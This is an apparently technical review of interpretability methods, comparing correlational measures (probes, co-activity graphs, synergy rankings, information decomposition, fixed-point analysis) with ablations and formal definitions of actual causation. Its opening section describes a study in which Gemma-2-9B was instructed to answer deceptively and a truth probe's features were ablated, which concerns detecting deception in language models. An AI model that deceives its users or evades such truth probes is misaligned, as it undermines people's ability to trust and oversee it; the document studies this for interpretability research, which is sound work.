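Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied whether the weights of an accurate probe show which parts of an activation affect behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". An existing truth probe, applied to layer 20, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

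The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to divide the layer's activations into 16,384 features. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ that depends on the input, so the probe's score is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

They ranked the features by alignment with the probe (the size of w · dᵢ) and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in fᵢ, measured with gradients. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and lists of other lengths, from 16 to 200, overlapped by 11% to 14%. Chance would give less than one shared feature in the top 100, so the rankings are related, but most features near the top of one are not near the top of the other.

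The researchers then ablated each group of features. Removing those that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12% and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%, a smaller difference.

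Further comparisons complicate the paper's title. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features with the largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
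| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The probe had found a direction that affects the model's answers, but alignment with that direction failed to identify the important features because it doesn't reflect how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. Gradients have a similar weakness, and features chosen by gradient alone did no better than those chosen by alignment.

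The best set of 16 features was selected using only the probe's weights and the recorded activations, without intervening on the model or computing gradients of its output. This is a good result for correlational measures, at least when the probe has already found a direction that matters. Ablation was still needed to learn which selection was best. The experiments covered one main task at one layer of one model. Of the 90 flipped answers in one breakdown, 86 went from "True" to "False", so removing the features pushed the model towards "False" and did not make it more honest.

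### Activity and contribution

The size of a unit's activity can be a misleading guide to its effect if that effect also depends on what later parts of the network do with the activity. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) extended Shapley values to give each unit a separate contribution at every time step. The contributions at each step add up to the network's output.

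One study first fed 30 waves into one unit. When the unit simply added its inputs, each wave's contribution equaled the wave itself. When it doubled the sum, the contributions doubled. When it passed the sum through tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, each wave's contribution also depended on the other waves. With two inputs, for instance, an input of 1 contributes 0.76 if the other is 0, but 0.40 if the other is 2.

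The researchers then trained an echo state network with 36 hidden units to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers. One unit was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Over time, some units' contributions rose and fell with their activity, others moved in the opposite direction, and some were unrelated to it.

Part of this mismatch comes from scale. The unit with the largest weight in the output layer had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, and the unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite pattern. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' activities plus a constant, so multiplying each unit's activity by its output weight also divides the output into parts, without any ablation. However, those parts include only direct effects. The network feeds its output back into itself, so removing a unit also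 changes the other units' later activity, and the Shapley values include these indirect effects.

Calculating Shapley values for every unit in a large network takes too much compute. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* instead estimates contributions from gradients. In the simplest version, a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The method, CODEC, normally uses integrated gradients, which make the contributions add up to the output score.

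The researchers applied CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs. The activations they analysed cannot be negative, but a channel's (feature map's) contribution to the score of the class the network chooses can be, so a strongly active channel may lower that score. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were.

CODEC then finds groups of channels that tend to contribute together. These groups were tested by ablating the channels with the largest weights in the group most closely associated with a class. Abolishing recognition of the class took fewer ablations when the groups were formed from contributions than when they were formed from activations. In one example, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced recognition of black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. In a vision transformer,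 contributions were again a better guide than activations to which channels to remove, though the ablations were less effective overall.

The contribution scores are estimated from gradients, so they can have the same errors as attribution patching, and the ablations are better evidence. The ablations show that the scores are useful for choosing which channels to remove, but not that each channel's score is accurate.

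### Graphs of co-activity

Another approach is to look for units whose activity is related to that of many others. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) does this in models that answer questions about images. For each image and question, a graph connects every pair of neurons in a layer by the correlation between their activations across tokens. A neuron's degree is the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with the others. Despite the word "structural" in the title, this is a correlational measure, because the graph does not describe the network's wiring.

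In principle, a unit's degree in a graph of correlated activity can be a badly wrong guide to its effect on the output. Suppose 20 units all copy a signal that doesn't affect the output, while another unit, uncorrelated with them, determines the output. Each copy is linked to the other 19, so its degree is at least 19, while the unit that determines the output has a degree near 0.

In two real models, the measure did much better than this. He and colleagues set 1% of a layer's neurons to zero, choosing them by degree, by the size of their activations or at random. Removing the neurons with the highest degree reduced accuracy the most, both on questions about colours and on questions about counting. In one model, either raising or lowering the activation of a single high-degree neuron was enough to hurt performance.

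Degree, a measure based on observed data, thus picked out causally important neurons better than activation size did. It is less clear what those neurons do. The same ones tended to have a high degree on many different inputs, and removing them damaged both tasks, so they may support the model's general operation. Setting them to zero may also push the model into unnatural states. The published comparisons come from the layer where each model was most sensitive. He and colleagues also did not compare degree with a ranking based on gradients or individual ablations. Their results support using degree to shortlist neurons for experiments.

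### When observation is enough

For a language model's prompt and output, observation gives the same answer as intervention. In medicine, the two can differ because people who take a drug may already be sicker than those who do not, and their illness also affects the outcome. No such common cause exists for a prompt. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes the prompt X as the model's only root variable, meaning that nothing else in the causal model influences it. The model then generates each token from a probability distribution that depends only on the tokens before it. Therefore

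P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y | do(X = x))

where Y is the output. Recording what the model does with a prompt and deliberately giving it that prompt are the same experiment.

Beckers proves that counterfactuals also reduce to this distribution, so running a different prompt shows what the model might have written had it been given that prompt. This part of the result relies on treating the choice of each token as truly random. If the choice instead depends on hidden random numbers that stay fixed when the prompt changes, the same observed probabilities are compatible with many different counterfactuals. In Beckers's example with two yes-or-no variables, the probability that a different prompt would have reversed the output can be either 0 or 1.

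The equality holds for the complete prompt, but not necessarily for one of its properties. If polite users tend to ask easier questions, the model will answer polite prompts correctly more often in conversation logs, even if politeness has no effect. To measure the effect of politeness, a researcher would have to change the wording while keeping the question the same.

Beckers explicitly leaves out interventions on a model's inner workings. An internal component is not a root variable, because the prompt influences it. The prompt can also affect the output through other components. Unit B in the copied-coin network was similarly misleading because the coin determined both B and the output.

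A complete layer is an exception. In the feedforward model from the beginning of this report, Y = f₃(H₂), so any input that produces a particular value of H₂ leads to the same output as setting H₂ to that value directly. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream recorded at every position. It is not generally true of a single unit, head or direction, because the rest of the layer varies along with it. The exception doesn't help much in practice, because two different inputs rarely produce the same complete state in a large layer. The records therefore seldom show what would happen if one part of the layer changed and the rest stayed the same.

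## What informational and dynamical measures show

Selectivity measures and probes relate a network's recorded activity at a single moment to some property. Informational measures can also detect information that is available only from several components together. Informational and dynamical measures can track a network's activity from one time step to the next.

### Information over time and in combination

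A variable's uncertainty in bits is called its entropy, H, and H(Y | X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, reviews several measures that extend this formula. Predictive information is the mutual information between a whole network's state at one step and its state at the next. Transfer entropy measures how much the present state of A helps to predict the next state of B, beyond what B's own present state already predicts:

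T(A → B) = H(B_next | B) − H(B_next | A, B)

Neither formula separates what two sources both reveal about a target from what they reveal only together. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition for this purpose. With two sources, it has four parts: redundant information, which either source provides, unique information from each source, and synergistic information, which requires both. The parts must satisfy

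- I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁
- I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂
- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

The standard example of pure synergy is exclusive or (XOR), where Y is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent fair coins, knowing one input leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each input alone therefore carries 0 bits about Y, but together they determine Y and carry 1 bit. The redundant and unique parts are 0, so the whole bit is synergistic. In the copied-coin network from the beginning of this report, A and B carry the same bit about the output, so all of it is redundant.

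These two cases each have only one solution without negative parts, but most cases have more than one, because there are three equations and four unknowns. For an AND gate with fair-coin inputs, each input carries 0.31 bits about the output and the pair carries 0.81 bits. The redundant part could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits, and the synergistic part anything from 0.19 to 0.5 bits. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) notes that researchers must add a definition that classical information theory does not supply, usually one of redundancy.

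Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the minimum information that any source provides about each outcome, averaged over outcomes. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this does not fully capture the concept. Two sources can provide equal amounts of information about different things. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coins and the target is the pair of them. Each source provides 1 bit, so the definition reports 1 bit of redundancy, although the coins share no information. The equations then require the synergy to be 1 bit as well, even though the target only lists the two results without combining them. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that researchers want some properties from a definition that are incompatible, so no single definition is best for every purpose.

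### Setting the states instead of observing them

All these quantities depend on a probability distribution over states. If the distribution comes from recordings, the result describes an association. If a researcher instead sets the states at random and applies the same formula, any information the next state carries about the current one must come from the network's own causal connections. Predictive information computed this way, with every current state equally likely, is called effective information.

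The two versions can differ greatly when a network visits only some of its possible states. Suppose a network has two on/off units, A and B, and the recordings show it alternating between 01 and 10, where the first digit is A and the second is B. At least four different networks would do this:

| Next A | Next B | 00 leads to | 11 leads to | Predictive information, observed | Effective information |
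|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 00 | 11 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| not A | not B | 11 | 00 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| not A | A | 10 | 01 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B or not A | A and not B | 10 | 10 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |

The observed value is 1 bit for every network, because each one spends half its time in each of two states, and each state determines the next. To compute effective information, a researcher starts the network equally often in each of its four states. The first two networks send these to four different states, which gives 2 bits. The third sends them to two states, two to each, which gives 1 bit. The fourth sends three of them to state 10, which gives 0.81 bits. Intervening can lower the value as well as raise it, because the calculation includes states that the network never enters by itself.

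Effective information does not distinguish the first network, where the units copy each other, from the second, where each unit reverses itself. Transfer entropy from A to B, computed from the recordings, is 0 in all four networks because B's present state already predicts its next one. This is misleading for the first network, where A alone determines B's next state. If the researcher sets the states at random, the transfer entropy becomes 1 bit in the first network and stays at 0 in the second, which is correct in both cases.

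Interventions do not remove the difficulty with XOR. If a researcher sets one input at random and the other also varies at random, the first input alone still provides zero information about the output, just as the average effect was zero in the earlier example with two coins.

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) applied effective information to layers of trained networks. They forced all the units in one layer into random states and measured the mutual information between that layer and the next. For a single connection into a sigmoid (S-shaped) unit, effective information peaked at a weight of about 2.7. With a smaller weight the receiving unit barely responds, and with a much larger one it saturates, so most changes in its input don't change its output. This is another reason not to rank connections by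 weight size alone.

During training, effective information changed most when the network's error was falling fastest, and it levelled off once the network began to overfit. These results come from three runs on each of two tasks, with very small networks. To keep the calculation manageable, Mattsson and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to 5 × 5 pixels and used only five of the ten digits. They still needed ten million random states to measure each layer, and they warn that wider layers may need many more. Most of those states would be unlike any that real inputs produce, an objection that also applies to some ablations.

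### Ranking attention heads by synergy

Informational measures would be more useful for large models if recordings alone could show which components matter. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) tested this on attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they tested it on experts, the alternative sub-networks that the model switches between.

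They gave each model prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to comforting someone after a loss, and recorded the length of every head's output vector at each of the 100 tokens the model wrote. For every pair of heads, they decomposed the information that the two current values carry about the two next values. They measured synergy as the part that is synergistic at both steps, and redundancy as the part that is redundant at both. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads on each average, and used the difference between a head's two ranks as its final position.

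Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, while heads in early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, a model with published training snapshots, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

The researchers then ablated heads or experts from most to least synergistic and, for comparison, in five random orders. They measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact and ablated models, feeding both the same text so that early differences could not accumulate. Ablating in order of synergy did more damage than ablating at random in all four models tested. In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in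 the most redundant quarter.

They also retrained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half or the redundant half, by about 1.4 and 5.0 times the typical variation between runs, respectively. When the model learned from worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that this kind of training encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can support, but they did not test that explanation.

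These results show that a ranking computed entirely from recordings can pick out heads that are more important than average. Riedl and Rosas offer a reason to expect this. Synergistic information is lost if any one of its sources fails, whereas redundant information survives in the remaining sources. But their argument is about information on the outcome of interest, while the ranking was based on information about the heads' own future activity, so two heads could be highly synergistic by that measure without affecting the answer.

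The definition of redundancy is another reason for doubt. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's definition in their methods, but Riedl and Rosas say the synergy study, which Rosas also worked on, used a simpler rule that defines redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. Both rules find one bit of synergy in the pair of independent coins. The study's target is also a pair, the next values of both heads, so some of the measured synergy may come from heads that are active independently of each other.

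Looking only at pairs of inputs can also miss synergy. If the output is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are on, no pair carries any information about it, but all three together determine it. Including larger groups quickly becomes impractical, since the decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four.

The synergy ranking largely follows the layers, so removing heads in that order strips the middle layers first, while a random order removes heads from every layer. The extra damage from the synergy order might therefore reflect the importance of the middle layers, or the effect of removing many heads from the same layers, rather than synergy. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help to separate these explanations.

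### Why the layer matters

An earlier study shows how much such a comparison can change the conclusion. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained fully connected networks to classify digits, clothing and small photographs. They treated each neuron as either on or off and measured its entropy, its mutual information with the class, and how strongly it singles out one class. They then ranked the neurons by each measure, ablated them cumulatively from one end of each ranking, and averaged the results over 35 to 50 networks.

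When the neurons in a digit-classifying network were ranked within each layer by how much information they carried about the class, removing the most informative generally did the most damage, and removing the least informative did the least. But when all the neurons were ranked together, removing the least informative did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was severe in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

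The information a neuron carries about the class can correlate positively with its importance within each layer but negatively when the layers are combined, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. First-layer neurons detect general features, so each carries little information about the class, but later layers depend on them. Second-layer neurons each carry more information, but many are redundant. For example, removing a first-layer neuron that carries 0.1 or 0.2 bits might lower accuracy by 10 or 20 points, respectively, while removing a second-layer neuron that carries 0.5 or 0.6 bits might lower it by only 1 or 2 points.

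The positive result within layers held for networks of ReLU units but was less clear for sigmoid units and for networks trained with batch normalisation, a method that rescales activations. Redundancy also limited the result. In one layer of the photograph classifier, the researchers had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. Two identical neurons get the same high mutual information score even if the network needs only one of them, and both inputs to an XOR get a score of 0. Like ablating one component at a time, mutual information works best when neurons contribute separately.

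### Fixed points

Dynamical measures describe a network's path through its possible states. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) calls a feedforward network static because it carries no internal state from one input to the next. Dynamical analysis therefore suits recurrent networks best, since their state at each step depends on the state before.

The usual first step is to look for fixed points, states that the network does not leave unless an input pushes it. Suppose a single unit's next value is tanh(2h), where h is its present value. It has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. The slope of the update rule at each point shows what happens nearby. At 0 the slope is 2, so any small displacement doubles at each step and the unit moves away. At ±0.96 the slope is 0.17, so a small displacement nearly vanishes within two steps. The unit therefore acts as a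 one-bit memory. This description predicts that pushing it from 0.96 down to 0.3 will have no lasting effect, but that pushing it to −0.1 will make it settle at −0.96.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, did the same for networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. If F is the update rule and h is now the list of all N units' values, a fixed point with no input satisfies h = F(h, 0). They searched for such points by starting from many states that the network had visited and adjusting h to minimise

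q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

The researchers counted a state as an approximate fixed point when q fell below 10⁻⁸, and found about 500 in each network. The points lay roughly along a curve, which they call a line attractor because nearby states move towards it and then stay almost still.

Near each fixed point h*, they replaced the network with a linear approximation:

Δhₜ = J_rec Δhₜ₋₁ + J_inp xₜ

Here Δh is the displacement from h*, x is the input word, and the two matrices J contain the slopes with respect to the state and the input. Each eigenvalue λ of J_rec determines how quickly one pattern of displacement fades. The pattern is multiplied by λ at each step and lasts about 1/|ln λ| steps, which is 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words, the slowest pattern lasted about 1,000 words and most of the others faded much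 sooner.

The slowest pattern pointed along the line. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along it, and neutral words hardly moved it. The network in effect kept a running count of positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in four kinds of recurrent network and three sets of reviews.

The approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The account also leaves out word order, so it cannot explain how a network might handle "not bad". On Yelp, the original network scored 95.1% and a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4%, so counting words could explain most of the network's accuracy, though the more interesting computation may lie in the small remaining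 difference.

Fixed-point analysis is partly causal because it uses more than observed data. To find a fixed point, researchers calculate where the network would go from states they choose, and each entry of J_rec is the effect of a slight change in one unit on another unit one step later. However, the analysis usually describes the network's state as a whole and covers only small changes near the chosen points.

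### Complexity of the activity

Lempel–Ziv complexity is a much coarser dynamical measure that researchers can compute from recordings alone. It measures how hard the activity is to compress. The researcher writes the units' on/off states as one string of 0s and 1s and reads it from left to right, ending each "word" as soon as it is one that has not appeared earlier in the string. The string 0101010101010101 has only three words: 0, 1 and the long repetition that follows. The string 0001101001000101 is just as long but has six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. Because longer strings tend to have more words, researchers usually divide the count by the average for randomly shuffled versions of the same string.

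A high value can come from a complicated network or from a simple one that copies a complicated input. Albantakis therefore also computed the measure after setting the network to every possible state and holding its inputs constant. In small evolved agents, this reversed the ranking of three tasks based on recordings. Neither version shows which unit produced the complexity, or whether the complexity had anything to do with the output.

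### Testing a dynamical account by perturbing the network

A description of the network's overall state can be correct and still not show which units maintain that state. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, explain why with a recurrent network whose memory depends on a few hidden quantities. With one such quantity, κ, the relations are

κ = average of nᵢ × rᵢ, and rᵢ = tanh(mᵢ × κ)

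where rᵢ is the activity of unit i once it has settled. The weight mᵢ determines how closely the unit's activity follows κ, and nᵢ determines how much the unit contributes to κ. A unit with a large m and an n of 0 follows the memory perfectly and does nothing to maintain it.

Dinc and colleagues trained a network to remember two bits, which gave it four stable fixed points, and then added 100 redundant units. They also added random connections within and between the two groups, so the new units did influence the original ones. Perturbing the original units changed the stored memory, but after the researchers perturbed the redundant units, the network quickly returned to its previous state with its memory intact. Neither recordings of tuning nor a map of which units connect would have separated the two groups. However, the researchers had added the redundant units deliberately, and they found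 few if any in similar networks that they had only trained, so such units may be less common in artificial networks than in brains.

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) used interventions to test a mechanism inferred from recordings. They trained recurrent networks of 50 units to judge either the colour or the direction of motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. They then fitted a circuit of eight nodes (two each for the cue, colour, motion and choice) to reproduce both the units' activity and the network's choices. They did not use the large network's connections in the fitting.

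The small circuit accounted for 96% of the variation in the units' activity. In this circuit, the cue for motion inhibits the colour nodes and the cue for colour inhibits the motion nodes, so the irrelevant feature cannot drive the choice. When Langdon and Engel translated the large network's connections into the circuit's terms, the translated connections correlated with the inferred ones at 0.89.

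A good fit does not guarantee the right mechanism, so the researchers tested the small circuit's predictions by changing the large network. When they weakened the pattern of connections corresponding to inhibition from the motion cue to the colour nodes, colour influenced the network's judgements of motion. When they weakened the pattern that links red to a rightward choice, the network made fewer rightward choices when colour was relevant. Both results matched the predictions.

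They also compared the circuit with a linear decoder trained to read the direction of motion. The decoder detected a strong motion signal even when motion was irrelevant, which seemed to contradict the idea that the network suppresses irrelevant motion. But pushing the units' activity along the decoder's direction had little effect on choices, while an equally large push along the small circuit's motion direction shifted them, so the unsuppressed signal hardly affected behaviour.

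An earlier fixed-point analysis of networks trained on a similar task found a mechanism that did not seem to need suppression. Langdon and Engel found the same mechanism in their own networks and concluded that it was a local description of the inhibitory circuit. They argue that a fixed-point account can predict what happens after a change in the state or the input, but not how the fixed points arise from the connections or how they would move if the connections changed. The small circuit can predict both, but it describes patterns spread across many units, so it does not give each unit a separate role.

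When Langdon and Engel applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing the same task, they again found that the irrelevant feature was suppressed. With a version of the model that had no connections between its nodes, they found much less suppression in the same recordings. They could not perturb the neurons to decide between the two models, so they compared the monkeys' correct and mistaken choices. The irrelevant signal was less suppressed before mistakes, as the inhibitory mechanism predicts, but this evidence is still correlational.

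## Tracing one particular output to its causes

Suppose a unit Y turns on when at least three of its four inputs, A, B, C and D, are on. Switching one input changes Y only when exactly two of the others are on, which is true in three of their eight possible states. If all states are equally likely, each input has the same average effect, 3/8. In a run where A, B and C are on and D is off, Y turns on. D did nothing to turn Y on in that run, even though its average effect is the same as A's.

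*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) explains that the usual test for an actual cause, which courts also use, is whether the event would have happened without it. A, B and C each pass this "but-for" test on the run above, and D fails it. But if all four inputs are on, every input fails, because Y stays on when any single input is turned off. A definition of actual cause therefore needs more than the but-for test.

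### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, a set of components with particular values is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The components had those values, and the outcome occurred.
2. Changing the components' values would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other components held at the values they actually had.
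3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Researchers can identify a cause despite its backup by holding other components fixed. Suppose the output is on if either a main unit or its backup is on, and the backup turns on only when the main unit is off. Turning off the main unit turns on the backup, so the output stays on. But the backup was off in the actual run, and if a researcher holds it off while turning off the main unit, the output turns off too. The main unit is therefore a cause of the output. Gong and colleagues did much the same when they ablated the Name Mover heads while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs.

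The third condition excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Halpern remarks that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

For an OR gate with both inputs on, the cause is the pair of inputs, and neither input is a cause by itself. For an AND gate with both inputs on, each input is a separate cause. The definition therefore distinguishes these two gates, even though their inputs have the same Shapley values. For the unit Y with all four inputs on, every pair of inputs is a cause, because turning off any two leaves too few on to activate Y.

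The earlier versions also allow researchers to set other components to values they did not have on the actual run. This makes each input to the OR gate a cause, which many people find more natural, but it can also produce false causes. Suppose a unit turns on if A and B are both on or if C is on, and that on this run A and C are on but B is off. C turned the unit on, but under the 2001 version A is also a cause, because A would have mattered if B had been on and C off. The 2005 version prevents this with an extra condition, and the 2015 version by allowing only actual values.

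All three versions give yes-or-no answers. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) describes a graded addition, the degree of responsibility, which equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the component. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one winning vote became decisive, so each winning voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, it is 1. Each input has a responsibility of 1/2 in the OR gate and 1 in the AND gate.

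### Causal strength in bits

Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *What Caused What?*, object that researchers have built definitions of actual cause by patching them after each new counterexample, which gives little confidence in cases nobody has tried. They started instead from five general requirements, adapted from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. The requirements apply to an event, meaning one or more units being in particular states at one time step:

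- **Realization:** the network must be able to make the transition in question.
- **Composition:** causes and effects can involve single units or groups.
- **Information:** an event must raise the probability of its cause above what it would be if nothing were known about the event.
- **Integration:** a group of units must do this to a greater extent than its parts do separately.
- **Exclusion:** an event has at most one actual cause.

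To calculate the probabilities, a researcher sets the network to each of its possible states equally often and finds the state that follows. Bayes' rule then gives π(x | y), the probability that some earlier units were in state x given the later event y. Units outside the supposed cause take all their possible values. If π(x) is the probability of x when nothing is known about y, then

cause information = log₂ [π(x | y) / π(x)]

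Suppose an OR gate has two inputs, A and B, and both are on. Three of the four input states turn the gate on (01, 10 and 11), and A is on in two of them. Learning that the gate is on therefore raises the probability that A was on from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The same is true of B. The probability that both were on rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which also gives 0.415 bits, so including the second input adds nothing.

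An AND gate turns on only when both its inputs, A and B, are on. If the gate is on, the probability that A was on rises from 1/2 to 1, which gives 1 bit, and the probability that both were on rises from 1/4 to 1, which gives 2 bits. The table adds two gates that also turn on when A and B are both on.

| The gate is on when | A on | B on | Both on | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either input is on (OR) | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | A or B, undetermined |
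| both inputs are on (AND) | 1 | 1 | 2 | the pair |
| the inputs are equal (XNOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | the pair |
| B is on or A is off | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | B |

On this run, all four gates have the same recorded activity and the same wiring, yet the causes differ. Mutual information does not distinguish OR from AND either. With random inputs, the two inputs together carry 0.81 bits about the output of either gate. That figure is an average over the four input states, three of which contribute 0.415 bits each and one of which contributes 2. The two gates differ only in the values for particular states. The state with both inputs on contributes 0.415 bits for the OR gate and 2 for the AND gate.

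Causal strength, or α (alpha), is the part of the cause information that remains after a test for irreducibility. The researcher divides the event and its supposed cause into parts, treats the parts as independent, and recalculates the probability. Of all the permitted divisions, the one that loses the least information determines the result:

α = min over divisions of log₂ [π(x | y) / π(x | y, divided)]

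A single output unit can't be split into parts, so the only possible division cuts it off from its cause completely. For the gates in the table, α therefore equals the cause information.

The test matters for groups. Suppose an OR gate and an AND gate share the inputs A and B, with A on and B off, so the OR gate is on and the AND gate is off. Together these outputs leave two input states, 01 and 10, so the actual one has a probability of 1/2. If the OR gate gives information only about A and the AND gate only about B, the actual value of each input has a probability of 2/3, and the product is 4/9. Then α = log₂(9/8), or 0.17 bits. This small remainder arises because the gates share their inputs, and α would be zero if each gate had its own.

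The actual cause is the candidate with the largest α. If a set ties with a smaller set inside it, the smaller set is chosen, which rules out the pair for the OR gate. A and B still tie, so Albantakis and colleagues say that the cause is one of them but leave it undetermined which one. For the unit Y with A, B and C on and D off, α is 0.68 bits for A alone, 1.26 for A and B, and 1.68 for A, B and C. Including D's off state leaves α at 1.68, so the cause is A, B and C together.

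The formalism can also be used to find the effects of events. Turning on either input to the OR gate raises the probability that the output is on from 3/4 to 1, which is again 0.415 bits. Turning on both raises it no further, so the pair has an α of zero in this direction. Each input therefore has an effect on the output, even though only one of them can be its cause.

For a single output unit, α is mutual information evaluated for one event, with the inputs set at random. This kind of causal analysis is therefore an informational measure itself, rather than an alternative to informational measures in general. It uses interventions instead of observed data and gives a separate value for each event.

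### Disputes over the requirements

The more relevant objections to integrated information theory concern whether its principles suit causation. The theory is also controversial as an account of consciousness, but the gate calculations are not about experience.

Exclusion is the most contentious. Halpern allows an effect to have several causes, and Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that people typically regard a lightning strike and a dropped match as two causes of a fire, whether or not either alone would have been enough. They reply that once the pair is also a candidate cause, it would be illogical to count each of the two and the pair as causes of the same event. But Halpern's third condition prevents this double counting without requiring a single cause. It also seems odd to say that only one of two identical inputs was the cause when nothing could determine which.

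The disagreement matters less if the two definitions are used for different purposes. When all four inputs to Y are on, the Halpern-Pearl causes are pairs of inputs, the smallest sets whose change would have turned Y off. Someone who wants to prevent the output needs to know these pairs. The other definition suits someone who wants to know what was enough to turn Y on. It takes the cause to be one of the four sets of three inputs, since three is the smallest number that suffices.

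Another dispute is over weighting all states equally. Dominik Janzing and colleagues had proposed a similar measure of causal influence that uses the probabilities with which states actually occur. Albantakis and colleagues respond that how often a state occurs should not affect what caused what on a given run. Ignoring frequency is reasonable for deciding which units are causes, but it makes the numbers hard to compare. If A is on 90% of the time and B half the time, the OR gate is on 95% of the time. Weighting by these frequencies reduces the strength of either input from 0.415 bits to 0.07, although the gate is the same.

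The numbers also depend on what the researcher treats as fixed, so two researchers who make different choices will report different strengths for the same run. If D is permanently off, Y can turn on only when A, B and C are all on, and their joint α rises from 1.68 bits to 3. Albantakis and colleagues regard this increase as correct, because three votes in favour matter more when the fourth voter is certain to vote against.

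### Causes of causes

So far the analysis covers one time step, whereas most outputs have a longer history. Juel and colleagues extended it backwards in their simulated agents, which have two sensors, four internal units (A to D) and two motor units. At one step, an agent moved right because its first motor was off and its second was on. The analysis found three direct causes:

| Event | Actual cause one step earlier | α |
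|---|---|---|
| First motor off | second sensor and D | 1.415 bits |
| Second motor on | second sensor, B and C | 0.415 bits |
| Both together | second sensor, B and C | 0.415 bits |

The first sensor connects directly to both motors but is not part of any of these causes. To go back another step, the researchers combined the units in the three causes and looked for the causes of that combined state. They repeated this until only sensors remained or they had gone back 15 steps.

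They summarised such a history by dividing each cause's α equally among its units. Here the sensor receives 0.98 bits and the internal units 1.26. The equal split is a convention, since neither the sensor nor the internal units alone were the actual cause.

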